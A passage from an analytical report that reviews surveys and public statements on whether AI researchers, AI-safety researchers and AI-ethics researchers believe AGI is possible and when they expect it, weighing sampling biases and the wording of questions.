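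It is also unclear how many people the 76% represents. Live Science reports it as 76% of 475 researchers, but 475 is the number who took any part in the survey, and they chose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% chose reasoning, 36% chose hype (covered in the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*), and 31% chose embodied AI. The percentages in the ethics and safety chapter, such as 49.38% and 71.88%, are consistent with 160 respondents, about a third of the total. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the 76% describes somewhere between 150 and 260 people.

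Those people chose the topic, which could bias the result in either direction, since AGI enthusiasts and researchers tired of hearing about AGI might both have been keen to answer. The hype chapter warns about this kind of self-selection in its own results, where 79% disagreed that the current perception of AI's capabilities matches reality. The 475 respondents were also not a cross-section of the field. About 20% were students, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research environment, and just over half were in North America. Large companies do much of the scaling that the question was about, so the people closest to that work were in a minority.

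O'Donovan and colleagues note that 77% of the survey's respondents put designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly. This result measures what respondents think researchers should work on, not whether they think AGI is possible. Someone could have this priority because she thinks AGI is impossible or because she thinks it is close and dangerous.

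### How the results fit together

Half of researchers call AGI inevitable, and three quarters doubt that scaling current approaches will produce it. These results are compatible, but if they hold for the same population, the two groups must overlap considerably. Suppose that 51 of every 100 researchers think AGI is inevitable and 76 doubt that scaling will produce it. Those numbers add up to 127, so at least 27 of the 100 must think that AGI is inevitable but will take something new.

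By the same arithmetic, the 76%, the best-known sceptical statistic, is weak evidence about feasibility. At most 24 of the 100 disagree that AGI is inevitable, and those who firmly believe it is impossible should be among them. Even if all 24 believed this and also doubted scaling, at least 52 of the 76 doubters, just over two thirds, would be sceptical only about the method. The two surveys sampled different people, so these figures are illustrative and could be off by a few points.

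The forecasts that Grace and colleagues collected in 2023, which put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 50%, are compatible with doubt about current methods. A researcher can hold both views if she expects someone to find better methods by then.

The 22% and 24% figures probably overstate how many researchers think AGI is impossible, too. Gates asked whether AGI will happen, and O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether it is inevitable, so both figures include sceptics who think AGI is possible. Some researchers may have changed their minds between 2022 and 2024, but the surveys' wording differs too much to show how many.

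| Source | Sceptical answer | Share | Who could give it and still think AGI possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates's interviews, 2022 | It won't happen | 22% | Someone who expects people to give up or stop first |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | Disagree that AGI is inevitable | 24% | Someone who thinks it likely but avoidable |
| AAAI, 2024–25 | Scaling current approaches is unlikely to yield AGI | 76% | Someone who expects a different method to work |

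Probably fewer than a quarter of AI researchers think AGI is impossible. The exact share is unknown because none of these surveys offered "AGI is impossible" as an answer. If most AI-ethics researchers held this view, they would differ from their colleagues in machine learning as well as from the safety community.

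## When do AI-safety researchers expect AGI?

The best recent evidence suggests that AI-safety researchers typically expect AGI in the early 2030s. It comes from a February 2026 survey at the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leading people in work on existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future). The organisers asked attendees about AGI, and 59 agreed to make their answers public. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, wrote most of the report, and the organisers checked its claims by hand.

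### A median of 2033

The Summit survey defined AGI as an AI system, or a collection of systems, that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. Its criteria for whether a job is automatable match those in ESPAI's question about the full automation of labour, but ESPAI's threshold is higher because it covers every occupation.

Attendees gave the year by which they put the chance of AGI at 50%. An optional question asked for the 25% year as well.

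| | 50% chance of AGI | 25% chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 59 | 48 |
| Median year | 2033 | 2030 |
| Middle half of answers | 2031–2036 | 2028–2031 |
| Full range | 2027–2045 | 2026–2040 |

Only 22% gave 2030 or earlier as the year by which AGI is 50% likely, while 73% gave 2035 or earlier. So these people expect AGI fairly soon, but most don't expect it within the next few years.

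All 59 respondents gave 2045 or earlier as the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of existing, so none of them thinks it is impossible. Some may still have doubts, since a person could give 2045 as that year and also a 40% chance that AGI is never built.

The narrow spread of dates shows that people's best guesses were similar, but it doesn't show how sure each person was. Someone who answers 2033 may still consider 2028 and 2080 quite possible. In January 2026, for example, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, gave a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195. The Summit survey didn't ask for dates at any probability above 50%, so it could not pick up a long tail like his.

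Several respondents said they gave later dates because the definition included physical work. One thought that more than 10% of roles, such as those of builders, barbers and restaurant servers, are manual or need something like a human body. If that is right, an AI that could do every desk job would still fall short of the definition's 90% threshold, and AGI would require better robots. Another respondent would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone. If everyone made the same adjustment, the median would fall between 2030 and 2032. Jobs such as barbering would not matter under the definition in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, which requires AI to be better at STEM research than the best human scientists.

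The form of the question may have had the opposite effect, making the Summit survey's dates earlier. The survey asked only for years, and in ESPAI, asking for years instead of probabilities produced much earlier dates. The Summit attendees had probably thought about timelines more than most AI researchers have, so the wording may have influenced them less, but the survey had no version that asked for probabilities to compare.

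### Dates and danger

Respondents also estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%, with estimates ranging from 5% to 95%. People who expected AGI earlier tended to give higher estimates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25).

Differences in AGI dates account for roughly 6% of the variation in the risk estimates (the square of the correlation). Someone whose date was one standard deviation earlier than average would typically give a risk only about six percentage points higher. If dates and risk estimates were unrelated, about one in twenty random samples of 59 people would still show a correlation at least this strong.

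The correlation may be weak partly because the survey includes nobody who expects AGI late. Someone who expected it in 2120 would have little reason to think AI will wipe out humanity before 2100, and including a few such people would probably strengthen the correlation. Among people who all expect AGI by 2045, you can't predict much about how worried someone is from the date they expect it.

The dates were more closely connected with what people wanted done. Attendees who saw at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2032 leaned towards devoting more resources to preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those with later dates leaned clearly towards devoting fewer.

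### Who attends, and who joins the field

Critics of the survey questioned whether the attendees represented AI-safety researchers in general. One objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared views common in effective altruism and at two of its hubs, the Constellation office in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. He guessed that this group accounts for about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. He also complained that attendees had been told to read memos by prominent members of the group, and that the poll then mostly amplified views that were already widely heard.

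The organisers agreed that his description of the guest list was fair for an event about existential risk, but they thought he exaggerated the effect of the memos. They recommended some memos at first, but soon ranked them by attendees' votes. Many attendees would have thought about the questions beforehand, and the organisers thought many had probably answered before reading the memos or the full agenda, though they lacked complete data. Their main impression was that leaders in the field hold a wide range of views.

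The guest list matters more for the AGI dates than the memos do. The disputed memos were arguments for more work on the danger of people using AI to seize power, which is no particular reason for readers to change the year they expect AGI.

Another critic named five schools of thought outside the group the guest list favoured: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Pause AI campaign, academic machine learning, research on multi-agent and political risks, and people around the AI company Anthropic. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. The critic was more concerned that the survey described its respondents as leaders and key thinkers, when any gathering that large would include many people who were neither.

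The mix of schools among respondents can greatly change a survey's result. In an earlier poll of 44 people working on long-term AI questions, respondents from MIRI gave an average chance of 80% that the future would be drastically worse because AI systems didn't do what their deployers intended, while respondents from OpenAI gave about 21%. Only a handful came from each organisation, and the question was about risk, so the schools may differ much less on dates. It is unclear whether a more balanced guest list would have moved the Summit's median earlier or later.

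A selection effect would remain even if every school had sent its fair share of people. As another commenter pointed out, people who think AGI is very far away are less likely to consider AI safety urgent, and so less likely to become leaders in the field.

Suppose 1,000 students are choosing careers. Half expect AGI by 2035, and half expect it after 2070. If 10% of the first group but only 2% of the second go into AI safety, the field gains 50 people who expect AGI by 2035 and 10 who expect it after 2070. In a survey, 83% of these new safety researchers would say they expect AGI by 2035, even though the students were evenly split and nobody changed their mind.

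That 83% would accurately describe what the new researchers believe, but it would be poor evidence about when AGI will arrive, because it mostly reflects who found the work worth doing. The same caution applies to the Summit's 2033 figure.

The commenter added that people who worry about the risks of today's AI but doubt that AGI is close will often identify as AI ethicists and probably wouldn't attend such a summit. If so, beliefs about AGI help determine which label a person adopts. Any survey would then show some difference between ethics and safety researchers, even if neither field influenced its members' opinions. Nearly all safety researchers accept that AGI can be built, which is not surprising, since hardly anyone who thinks it impossible would spend a career trying to align it.

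### Other polls of alignment researchers

Few other polls have asked safety researchers when they expect AGI. In spring 2024, AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all recruited through posts on the forum LessWrong (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*). Most respondents were under 30, and only about 40% had been in the field for two years or more, although 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation.

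AE Studio offered to donate $40 to AI-safety organisations for each eligible respondent. The donations it lists total $3,720, enough for 93 people, so about a quarter of the sample may not have qualified. Berg and colleagues say they generally kept everyone in the analysis, and that stricter criteria made no significant difference to the main results.

Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Most did not expect AGI within five years (by spring 2029). They gave similar answers about superintelligence.

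This fits the Summit results, where no more than 22% could have given AGI even odds by 2029. But the five-year limit makes it hard to tell when people do expect AGI, because someone who expected it in 2031 and someone who thought it impossible could both disagree with the statement. The two surveys also asked different people different questions, so comparing them can't show whether the field's expected dates changed between 2024 and 2026.

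Berg and colleagues also asked respondents to predict how the alignment community as a whole would answer. Respondents thought that most of their peers expected AGI within five years. So safety researchers seem to have shared the common, exaggerated picture of their own field. Perhaps the people who expect AGI soonest write about their predictions most often. An outsider reading the same posts could easily get the same impression.

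A more recent poll, *What is the alignment community thinking* (2026), reports no findings about when AGI will arrive. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML) put 14 statements to a panel of 14 researchers and 15 statements to voters on an online forum for effective altruists, who cast 1,444 votes in all. Nearly half of the panel seemed to work mainly on animal welfare, digital minds or extreme suffering, so any answers it gave about timing would have been a poor guide to the field. CaML describes the poll as a first probe and would like to see a more rigorous study of opinion among alignment researchers.

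The published results of these polls also leave out the method claim, so the evidence on it comes from what individual researchers have said.

### Safety researchers who doubt language models

Some prominent safety researchers think language models will not lead to AGI. One is Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn the way the human brain does. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he says that language models will not scale to superintelligence, "not soon, not ever". His claim covers models that handle images, as well as today's reasoning models (which are trained further on problems with checkable answers) and agents (which are equipped with tools and supporting software).

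Byrnes has no doubt that AGI is possible. He says it should be able to do things like found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. He reasons that since people can do this, some algorithm can too. He thinks language models are the wrong kind of algorithm because almost all their power comes from imitating human text. Imitation quickly brings a model up to the level of existing human knowledge, but it's unclear how the model would get much further.

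He compares this with how children learn. Children who grow up without a grammatical language to copy can create one together, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language. A language model trained on material without grammatical language would not invent any.

The comparison is less persuasive for models that also learn by trial and error, because they can in principle find solutions that no person has written down. Byrnes states his view of language models without trying to prove it and accepts that he could be wrong. This view was still in the essay after he added a note on a related point in July 2026.

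Byrnes rejects the method claim but still thinks a new kind of AI will arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years", or between about 2030 and 2050, though he stresses that nobody knows. Deep learning, which uses large neural networks and underlies most modern AI, was a minor research area as recently as 2012, and the first large language models appeared only five years before GPT-4.

The weakness of current methods doesn't reassure him either. He expects superintelligence to follow within about two years once researchers find the right algorithm, perhaps from a small group with little computing power. According to a reply to the essay, the change would be more gradual, because developers would first build weaker versions of the new system and combine them with language models.

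Byrnes believes he is in a small minority. He guesses that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. When he opened the Alignment Forum, a site for technical safety research, he scrolled through 20 posts before he found one that wasn't about today's language models and didn't assume they would scale.

That is weak evidence for a figure of 95%. Language models are the systems that exist, and a researcher can test them for deception without believing they will lead to AGI. Byrnes also says that many of these people, when asked directly, agree that AI methods may change in important ways before superintelligence, but seem to assume no such change when they answer other questions. A survey that asked about the method claim might find much more doubt than his guess implies.

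Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the leading AI textbook, shares some of Byrnes's doubts. When the AAAI survey found widespread scepticism about scaling, he told Live Science that the gains from scaling had been "incremental and expensive" since soon after GPT-4's release. In a January 2026 interview with the German newspaper Handelsblatt, he described reasoning models as language models combined with older algorithms that search systematically through possible steps of reasoning. He considered them closer to AGI than language models alone, but thought they would probably not be enough without new ideas.

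Russell's gut feeling was that the necessary breakthroughs had about a 25% chance of coming before the AI investment bubble burst. He gave no date for either event. The 25% isn't his estimate of the overall chance of AGI, because researchers could still make the breakthroughs after the bubble burst.

Russell objected when the interviewer called him a sceptic, saying that someone who keeps nuclear reactors from exploding isn't a sceptic about nuclear power. He considered the 25% outcome worse in some ways, because companies would have AGI and no way to control it. Three weeks later, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reported his warning that the AI race could risk human extinction.

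Others in the community think that even if AGI needs a new method, it won't take much longer to arrive. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, notes that five years passed between the invention of the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and ChatGPT. Developers spent most of that time scaling up, and companies have since built the necessary computing power. If someone invented a new method in 2030, he argues, a leading company could quickly use it to train models the size of a human brain. He also argues that language models still improve as they grow, so there is less reason to think a new method is needed.

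In 2026, Buck Shlegeris, who leads the safety organisation Redwood Research, put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. This implies he thinks AI capable of a takeover is at least that likely to exist by about 2036.

The Summit's median of 2033 falls within Byrnes's range of 2030 to 2050. Two safety researchers could therefore give the same year while disagreeing about whether language models will lead to AGI, and a survey of dates alone would miss that disagreement. Byrnes complains that many people recognise only two positions: either language models will reach AGI within a couple of years, or the whole idea is hype. He thinks AGI would call for urgent planning even if it were 25 years away.

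## Has anyone surveyed AI-ethics researchers about AGI?

A limited search found no poll asking FAccT authors, AIES authors or AI ethicists in general whether AGI is possible or when it might arrive, though an obscure or unpublished one could exist. The large surveys of AI researchers include some ethics researchers but don't report their answers separately, so the remaining evidence is indirect.

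### A poll of the FAccT community

*Taking Stock at FAccT* (Dudy, Simson and Long, 2026) describes the nearest thing to a survey of AI-ethics researchers. In a workshop at the 2025 FAccT conference, six people wrote 33 statements by completing openings such as "FAccT is…" and "FAccT should not…". Dudy and colleagues put these on Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" and can add their own statements. When voting closed on 1 August, 128 people had taken part, equivalent to about 6.5% of the membership of the community's main Slack channel.

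None of the 59 statements in the final list mentions AGI. They cover topics like poster sessions, visas, plastic waste, corporate sponsors and whether the conference should be vegetarian. The conference's official 2025 survey doesn't mention AGI either. Its 26 questions are mostly about the talks, the venue and how welcome people felt.

This silence on AGI is almost no evidence of what the voters believe about it. The organisers asked about a conference, and a person's view of AGI has no bearing on questions such as whether PhD students should attend free. Voters didn't have to use the set openings for the 26 statements they added later, but by then it was clear that the topic was the conference.

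The participants in this exercise voted on the future of FAccT and its research field, not on AGI. It could be mistaken for a poll about AGI because *Participatory Governance for AGI Societal Impact*, a paper on the website of the machine-learning conference ICLR, seems to describe the same exercise and offers it as a model for governing AGI's effects on society.

The same method could produce the missing survey with little effort. Any voter could have added the statement "AGI is impossible", and half of the statements drew at least 91 votes. A random sample of that size would usually give a result within about ten percentage points of the community's true figure. This sample wasn't random, because the organisers invited everyone on a mailing list and a Slack channel, and they can't tell how well the voters represent the rest. Someone would also have to include the AGI statement from the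 start, since only 9 of the 128 voters came back to vote on newer statements.

### Who gets an invitation

ESPAI's organisers recruit people who publish at general AI venues. In 2023 they increased the number of venues from two to six, but Margaret Mitchell complained to Scientific American that they still left out FAccT and AIES, which she considers the top venues for AI and ethics.

ESPAI still reaches some ethics researchers despite leaving out those venues. Mitchell received an invitation, and anyone who publishes at both FAccT and NeurIPS could get one. The survey is more likely to miss the lawyers, philosophers and sociologists who publish only at ethics conferences. Their views on AGI may differ from those of a computer scientist who builds fairness tools, so the ethics researchers ESPAI reaches may not represent the others.

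Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the four venues added in 2023 had similar opinions to those from the original two. This is some evidence that the choice of machine-learning conference matters little, but it doesn't show whether FAccT researchers would have similar opinions, because none of the six venues specialises in ethics.

The 2024 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues drew instead on four categories of a preprint repository. They say this includes social scientists who study AI, but they didn't use the repository's category for computers and society, an obvious place for ethics papers. Someone who measured racial bias in a language model might still be included if she filed her paper under language, one of the four categories, but a legal scholar writing about police use of facial recognition probably wouldn't be.

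Even ethics researchers who reply have little effect on the total. If they made up 3% of the 4,260 people in O'Donovan and colleagues' final dataset, there would be about 130 of them. If all of them disagreed that AGI is inevitable, they would account for only three percentage points of the 24% who disagreed. That 24% could also come entirely from other respondents, so it is compatible with ethics researchers all rejecting the statement or all accepting it.

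*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports the answers of 524 people who had published at leading AI and machine-learning conferences. They overwhelmingly opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but were less opposed to other military work, especially on logistics. The survey covers machine-learning researchers' views on an ethical question, so it doesn't show what ethics researchers think about AI's prospects. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* compares safety researchers with academics and engineers, so any ethics researchers in the sample would most likely be among the academics.

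### Who declines

Mitchell said she ignored her ESPAI invitation because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers "asking me to do more work". If people skip the survey because they are busy, and busy people hold the same mix of views on AGI as everyone else, their absence shrinks the sample without biasing it.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, told Scientific American that he declined to take the survey after reading the questions, because many of them were written from the perspective of people worried about existential risk. Some also asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will eventually be built, which he said not every AI researcher takes for granted. If people who doubt that AGI is feasible tend to decline for similar reasons, the survey would underestimate how common that doubt is.

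Some people with such objections still take part. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered the survey and later regretted it. He thought its vague extinction scenarios drew attention away from "much more urgent issues that are happening right now". Many ethics researchers make the same complaint, so some of them may have answered too.

Nobody knows whether ethics researchers were less likely to reply. Grace and colleagues compared respondents with non-respondents, but they didn't look at whether people worked on ethics.

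### Do people who worry about present harms doubt AGI?

Another approach is to look at researchers in any field who share the concerns of AI ethics. O'Donovan and colleagues asked respondents about their main worry and sorted the 3,718 written answers. Bias came up in 4.5%, concentration of power in 3.9% and inequality in 3.8%, or roughly 140 to 170 people each. If these people were less likely than others to think AGI inevitable, that would support the common picture of ethics researchers.

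O'Donovan and colleagues don't give that result. They compare people who think AGI is inevitable with "non-believers", but only for some worries:

| Main worry about AI | Think AGI is inevitable | "Non-believers" |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk or alignment | 5% | 1% |
| Privacy | 5% | 2% |
| Hype | 2% | 10% |
| Bias | Not reported | Not reported |
| Inequality | Not reported | Not reported |
| Concentration of power | Not reported | Not reported |

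They say they ran these tests selectively, so the missing results could mean that they found no difference or never looked for one. In a sample this large, a gap of about two percentage points would have been statistically significant for a worry as common as bias. If they did test for a difference and would have reported it, the real difference is probably small.

The privacy result doesn't fit the stereotype, because privacy is a standard topic in AI ethics, yet people who thought AGI inevitable named it more often than "non-believers" did. If the "non-believers" are the 24% who disagreed that AGI is inevitable, then among 1,000 researchers, about 26 who think AGI inevitable and 5 who disagree would name privacy as their main worry. So 84% of the people who named privacy and took a side on AGI would think it inevitable, compared with 68% of everyone who took a side.

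The paper gives the same p-value, 0.00002, for this result and for two unrelated ones, which may be a copying error. But the rounded percentages alone suggest that the gap is too large to be due to chance.

The pattern is reversed for hype. By the same calculation, about 10 people who think AGI is inevitable would name hype as their main worry, compared with about 24 who disagree. Ethics researchers often complain about hype too, but the link between worrying about hype and doubting that AGI is inevitable is unsurprising, since people who think AI is overhyped will often think the same of AGI.

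The comparison suggests that concern about AI's present harms needn't come with doubts about AGI. But it doesn't identify ethics researchers, since an engineer who has never read a FAccT paper can worry about privacy, and someone who studies bias may worry most about jobs.

### What language researchers said in 2022

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* offers older evidence of the same kind, from May and June 2022, before ChatGPT. Of the 327 respondents in the main analysis, 58% agreed that understanding AGI's potential development, benefits and risks should be a significant priority for their field. Respondents were asked for their subfields. The discussion of the results compares men with women, academia with industry, and different regions, but not subfields, so it doesn't show whether respondents who worked on ethics thought differently about AGI.

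It does show which opinions went together. The organisers used principal component analysis, which looks for groups of answers that tend to vary together across respondents. In one pattern, people who thought AGI was important also tended to think that recent work was a step towards it. They also tended to share two typical concerns of AI ethics, agreeing that releasing easily misused systems was unethical and that the carbon footprint of large models was a major concern.

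A stronger pattern, closer to the stereotype, links concern about carbon with the views that the field focuses too much on scale and that language models can't understand language. People who held the last view were also less likely to think that recent work was moving towards AGI. In the weaker pattern, by contrast, concern about carbon went with interest in AGI. The two patterns together account for only about 17% of the variation in answers, and the organisers caution that correlations this weak don't divide people cleanly into camps.

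Answers from women and members of under-represented minorities also suggest that worry about present harms and worry about catastrophe may go together. Overall, 36% of respondents thought it plausible that decisions by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, compared with 46% of women and 53% of under-represented minorities. The organisers suggest that these groups may be more pessimistic because of the harm AI already does to them. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, women were also twice as likely as men to name bias as their main worry (8% against 4%), but the women who worry about bias may not be the ones who fear catastrophe. A catastrophe also wouldn't require AGI, since a much simpler system could cause one if someone put it in charge of weapons.

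Unlike ESPAI, this survey let people reject the concept claim. They could answer that a question was "ill-posed", that they didn't know enough, or that they preferred not to say. Fewer than 20% chose any of these options on any question, including the two about AGI, so most language researchers were willing to take a side. But the survey didn't define AGI, so people could answer even if they thought their colleagues used the term badly.

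Respondents' choice of charity may also indicate which of them were sympathetic to AI ethics. The organisers gave $10 for each person who completed the survey to a charity of that person's choice, and $1,140 went to the Distributed AI Research Institute, Alex Hanna's organisation. So 114 of the 480 people who finished the survey, or 24%, chose an organisation closely associated with AI ethics. Comparing their answers to the AGI questions with everyone else's would be a better test than looking at carbon, but the paper doesn't report their answers separately. The test would still be rough, because the other choices were a Covid-19 fund and two charities that help poor people, and some respondents may have picked the institute because it was the only one that worked on AI.

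### What people publish and applaud

Published writing is an uncertain substitute for the missing surveys. A 2021 discourse analysis covered 81 academic articles and books on the ethics of AGI, about half from an engineering database and half from a philosophy database. Writers in both groups treated AGI mainly as a possible threat to humanity's survival, but the philosophical writers were more doubtful about predictions of when it would arrive. If the philosophical writers represented AI-ethics researchers, the common picture of those researchers would be wrong, because these writers took the possibility of AGI very seriously while doubting the forecasts.

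The sample doesn't represent AI-ethics researchers, though, because it included only texts about both ethics and either AGI, superintelligence or high-level machine intelligence. People who consider AGI a fantasy have little reason to write about which moral rules it should follow, so they would mostly be missing from the sample, even if there were many of them. So would ethics researchers who write only about present harms.

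The philosophical side also includes AI-safety writers such as Nick Bostrom and Roman Yampolskiy. The analysis sorted texts by database rather than by the author's field, and works by Yampolskiy appear on both sides. The analysis is therefore better evidence of how different writers approach AGI safety than of how ethics researchers differ from safety researchers.

Audience reactions at conferences can also mislead. At FAccT's 2025 town hall, someone received a standing ovation for raising concerns about the conference's relationship with corporate funding. Dudy and colleagues, who were all at the conference, say the ovation could have been taken for broad agreement. But when people voted anonymously on Polis, they were divided over how much corporate money the conference should take. Not all the voters were in the hall, so the two groups may have held different views. Still, if a FAccT audience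 applauds a speaker for mocking AGI, the applause may not show how many of them think AGI is impossible.

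## What have AI-ethics researchers said in public about whether AGI is possible?

No poll shows what AI-ethics researchers think about AGI, so the most direct evidence is what individuals have said publicly. Most of the statements below criticize the term "AGI", the companies that use it, or the idea that language models will lead to it. Some of the best-known statements use words like "myth", "hype" and "snake oil", which can sound like claims that AGI will never be built, but people also use those words for real products that are oversold. Emily Bender comes closest to rejecting feasibility, though her wording stops short of calling AGI impossible.

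### A test for denials

A researcher who dismisses AGI might think that it isn't feasible, that current methods won't produce it, that the term is flawed, or only that it won't arrive soon. She might think AGI is possible, or even near, and object to something else about it. Or she might not have expressed a view on whether it is feasible. Tone doesn't help much in telling these positions apart, because a scornful writer could hold any of them.

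Saying that AGI is impossible is different from saying that language models will never get there, that the term is too vague, or that companies were exaggerating in 2025. If engineers in 2090 built a machine that matched people at nearly every cognitive task, using a method nobody has thought of yet, only the first claim would turn out to be false.

On their podcast, Bender and Hanna went through *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, an October 2023 essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig. Bender said that she and Hanna "disagree wholeheartedly". That remark denies only that AGI had already arrived, so it would still hold if AGI were built in 2090.

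Calling AGI "hype" also leaves unclear whether the speaker thinks it is possible. Live Science published an extract from Bender and Hanna's 2025 book *The AI Con* as *Foolhardy at best and deceptive and dangerous at worst*, and told readers in the headline not to believe the hype because AGI isn't what billionaires say it is. Billionaires could easily be wrong about what AGI is, or when it will come, and still be right that someone can build it.

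### Two hard cases: "myth" and "mythology"

In *The Myth of AGI* (June 2025), Hanna and Bender use the title phrase only once in the body of the essay, to describe people who believe that working on superintelligence is "the only and best thing humans can do right now" and that it will bring an age of abundance. The myth is a belief about priorities and rewards. Although the title looks like a plain denial that AGI is possible, someone can reject that belief without doubting that AGI can be built.

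Most of the essay is about the political effects of this belief. Hanna and Bender object to former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's argument that AI systems' emissions don't matter because AGI will solve climate change. They also say that promises of AGI helped motivate a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the US House of Representatives had passed in a funding bill. They advise readers who hear about AGI's promise or threat to ask which social problems the speaker wants to paper over.

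Two passages in the essay come closer to addressing whether AGI is feasible. Hanna and Bender describe ChatGPT as good at one thing, predicting words from other words, which is a doubt about current methods. They also say that hopes of a benevolent "robot god", and fears of one that wipes out humanity, would be fringe ideas if powerful executives didn't hold them. But AGI could exist without fulfilling those hopes or fears. Hanna and Bender criticize the term and short timelines, but by the 2090 test they don't deny in the essay that AGI is feasible.

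*The AGI Mythology*, from the AI Now Institute, is harder to interpret. AI Now is a policy research organisation that studies the power of technology companies. The text, which cites sources up to May 2025, says power would become even more concentrated "if AGI ever were achieved". This is weak evidence that its writers think AGI is possible, since people also use such phrases about things they consider impossible. But it shows that their case against AGI talk doesn't depend on AGI being impossible.

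Some of their evidence is about methods, such as the AAAI survey's results on scaling and neural networks. They also give what they call a more fundamental argument, which they attribute to Bender, the political scientist Henry Farrell and others. According to this argument, large models can "never be intelligent in the way that humans, or even bumble-bees" are, "because AI cannot, in fact, create".

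The sentence refers first to large models and then to AI. If "AI" there means the large models of 2025, the claim is about one method, and a different kind of machine in 2090 wouldn't refute it. If it means any machine anyone could ever build, the claim is that AGI is impossible. The next sentence supports the narrower reading, because the institute says there that AI can only reflect, compress or remix what people have already created. That describes a model trained on human text, but not a robot that learns by trial and error, and the institute gives no argument about such a robot.

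### Objections to the word

Margaret Mitchell's testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee on 17 September 2024 included an appendix on common misunderstandings (Mitchell, 2024). In one heading, she calls "general purpose" "a myth (or a way of not being clear)". The words in brackets show that "myth" can mean something quite mild in this debate. The heading is also about the label "general purpose", which companies apply to existing systems.

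She explained her view more fully the following March, when Hendrix (2025) interviewed her and two co-authors for the podcast episode *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* Developers, she said, train a model on newspapers, blog posts, fan fiction, pictures of cats and much else, and call the result "general" without examining what went in, so they can't predict well how it will behave. In her view, generality consists of many components that someone needs to specify, and doesn't exist as a thing apart from them. This is a complaint about careless engineering, which developers could address by documenting and choosing their data.

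Mitchell also predicted that organisations would announce AGI "in the foreseeably near future", because they had spent so much money on it. She expected the announcement whether or not the system qualified as AGI, so her prediction is not a timeline for building AGI.

Three months later, Margaret Mitchell made the remark quoted in the headline of Slashdot's *AI Ethics Pioneer Calls Artificial General Intelligence 'Just Vibes and Snake Oil'*. The full remark, from an interview with the Financial Times, begins "But as for now", which limits it to the present, but the headline omits those words. Time's profile *Margaret Mitchell* similarly places her in a camp that considers AI less powerful than many people claim, which is also a view about existing systems.

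Eryk Salvaggio, who teaches humanities and design at the Rochester Institute of Technology, was another guest on Hendrix's podcast. He called the field's orientation towards AGI "a fantasy about the salvation of concentrated power", using the word that the stereotype attributes to ethics researchers. He explained the fantasy as the belief that a machine could settle questions that democracies settle through argument, such as what to do about climate change. He also said that AGI is "literally not a technology at the moment" and that policymakers should treat it as a political proposal. His criticism of the fantasy doesn't rule out AGI, since a machine could match people at every desk job and still be a poor substitute for a parliament.

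*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, the paper that brought the three guests together, is the most careful of the critiques. In it, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) urge AI researchers to drop AGI as their unifying aim. They describe six "traps" that they say talk of AGI makes worse. In one, the "illusion of consensus", people use a shared term and wrongly assume they share a goal. In another, "generality debt", researchers call a system general and put off deciding what it should be able to do.

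Some AI-ethics researchers list eight things that "general" can mean in machine learning. A system might perform a wide variety of tasks, be able to learn any task from training, or cope with data unlike anything it was trained on. A forecaster could be right about when AI will meet one of these definitions and wrong by decades about another.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues compare AGI with privacy and fairness, which researchers also define in conflicting ways, and say that such disagreement isn't inherently a problem. Some mathematical definitions of fairness are even incompatible with one another. Many AI-ethics researchers spend their careers studying fairness without an agreed definition, and nobody infers from this that they think fairness can't exist.

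The paper takes no position on whether AGI is possible. Its sixteen authors decline to define AGI. They also discuss a rival proposal, that better definitions could make AGI a good goal, and admit that they can't rule out versions of AGI research that avoid the traps. With so many possible conceptions of AGI, they write, it would be implausible for them to "draw definitive conclusions". If they had all believed AGI impossible, they could have argued more simply that a field shouldn't organise itself around something that can't be done. They don't make that argument, which suggests that some of them didn't believe AGI was impossible, or at least that the group couldn't agree on it.

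The paper also relays an argument by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres that good engineers test a product under standard operating conditions, and that a system meant to work in any environment has no such conditions. This argument is a reason to think AGI would be unsafe, and it matters more if AGI can be built.

If "AGI" has no definite meaning, then "AGI is impossible" is no clearer than "AGI will arrive by 2030". Critics who think the term is this vague cannot consistently make either claim unless they first replace "AGI" with something more specific.

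### Bender on whether intelligence is computable

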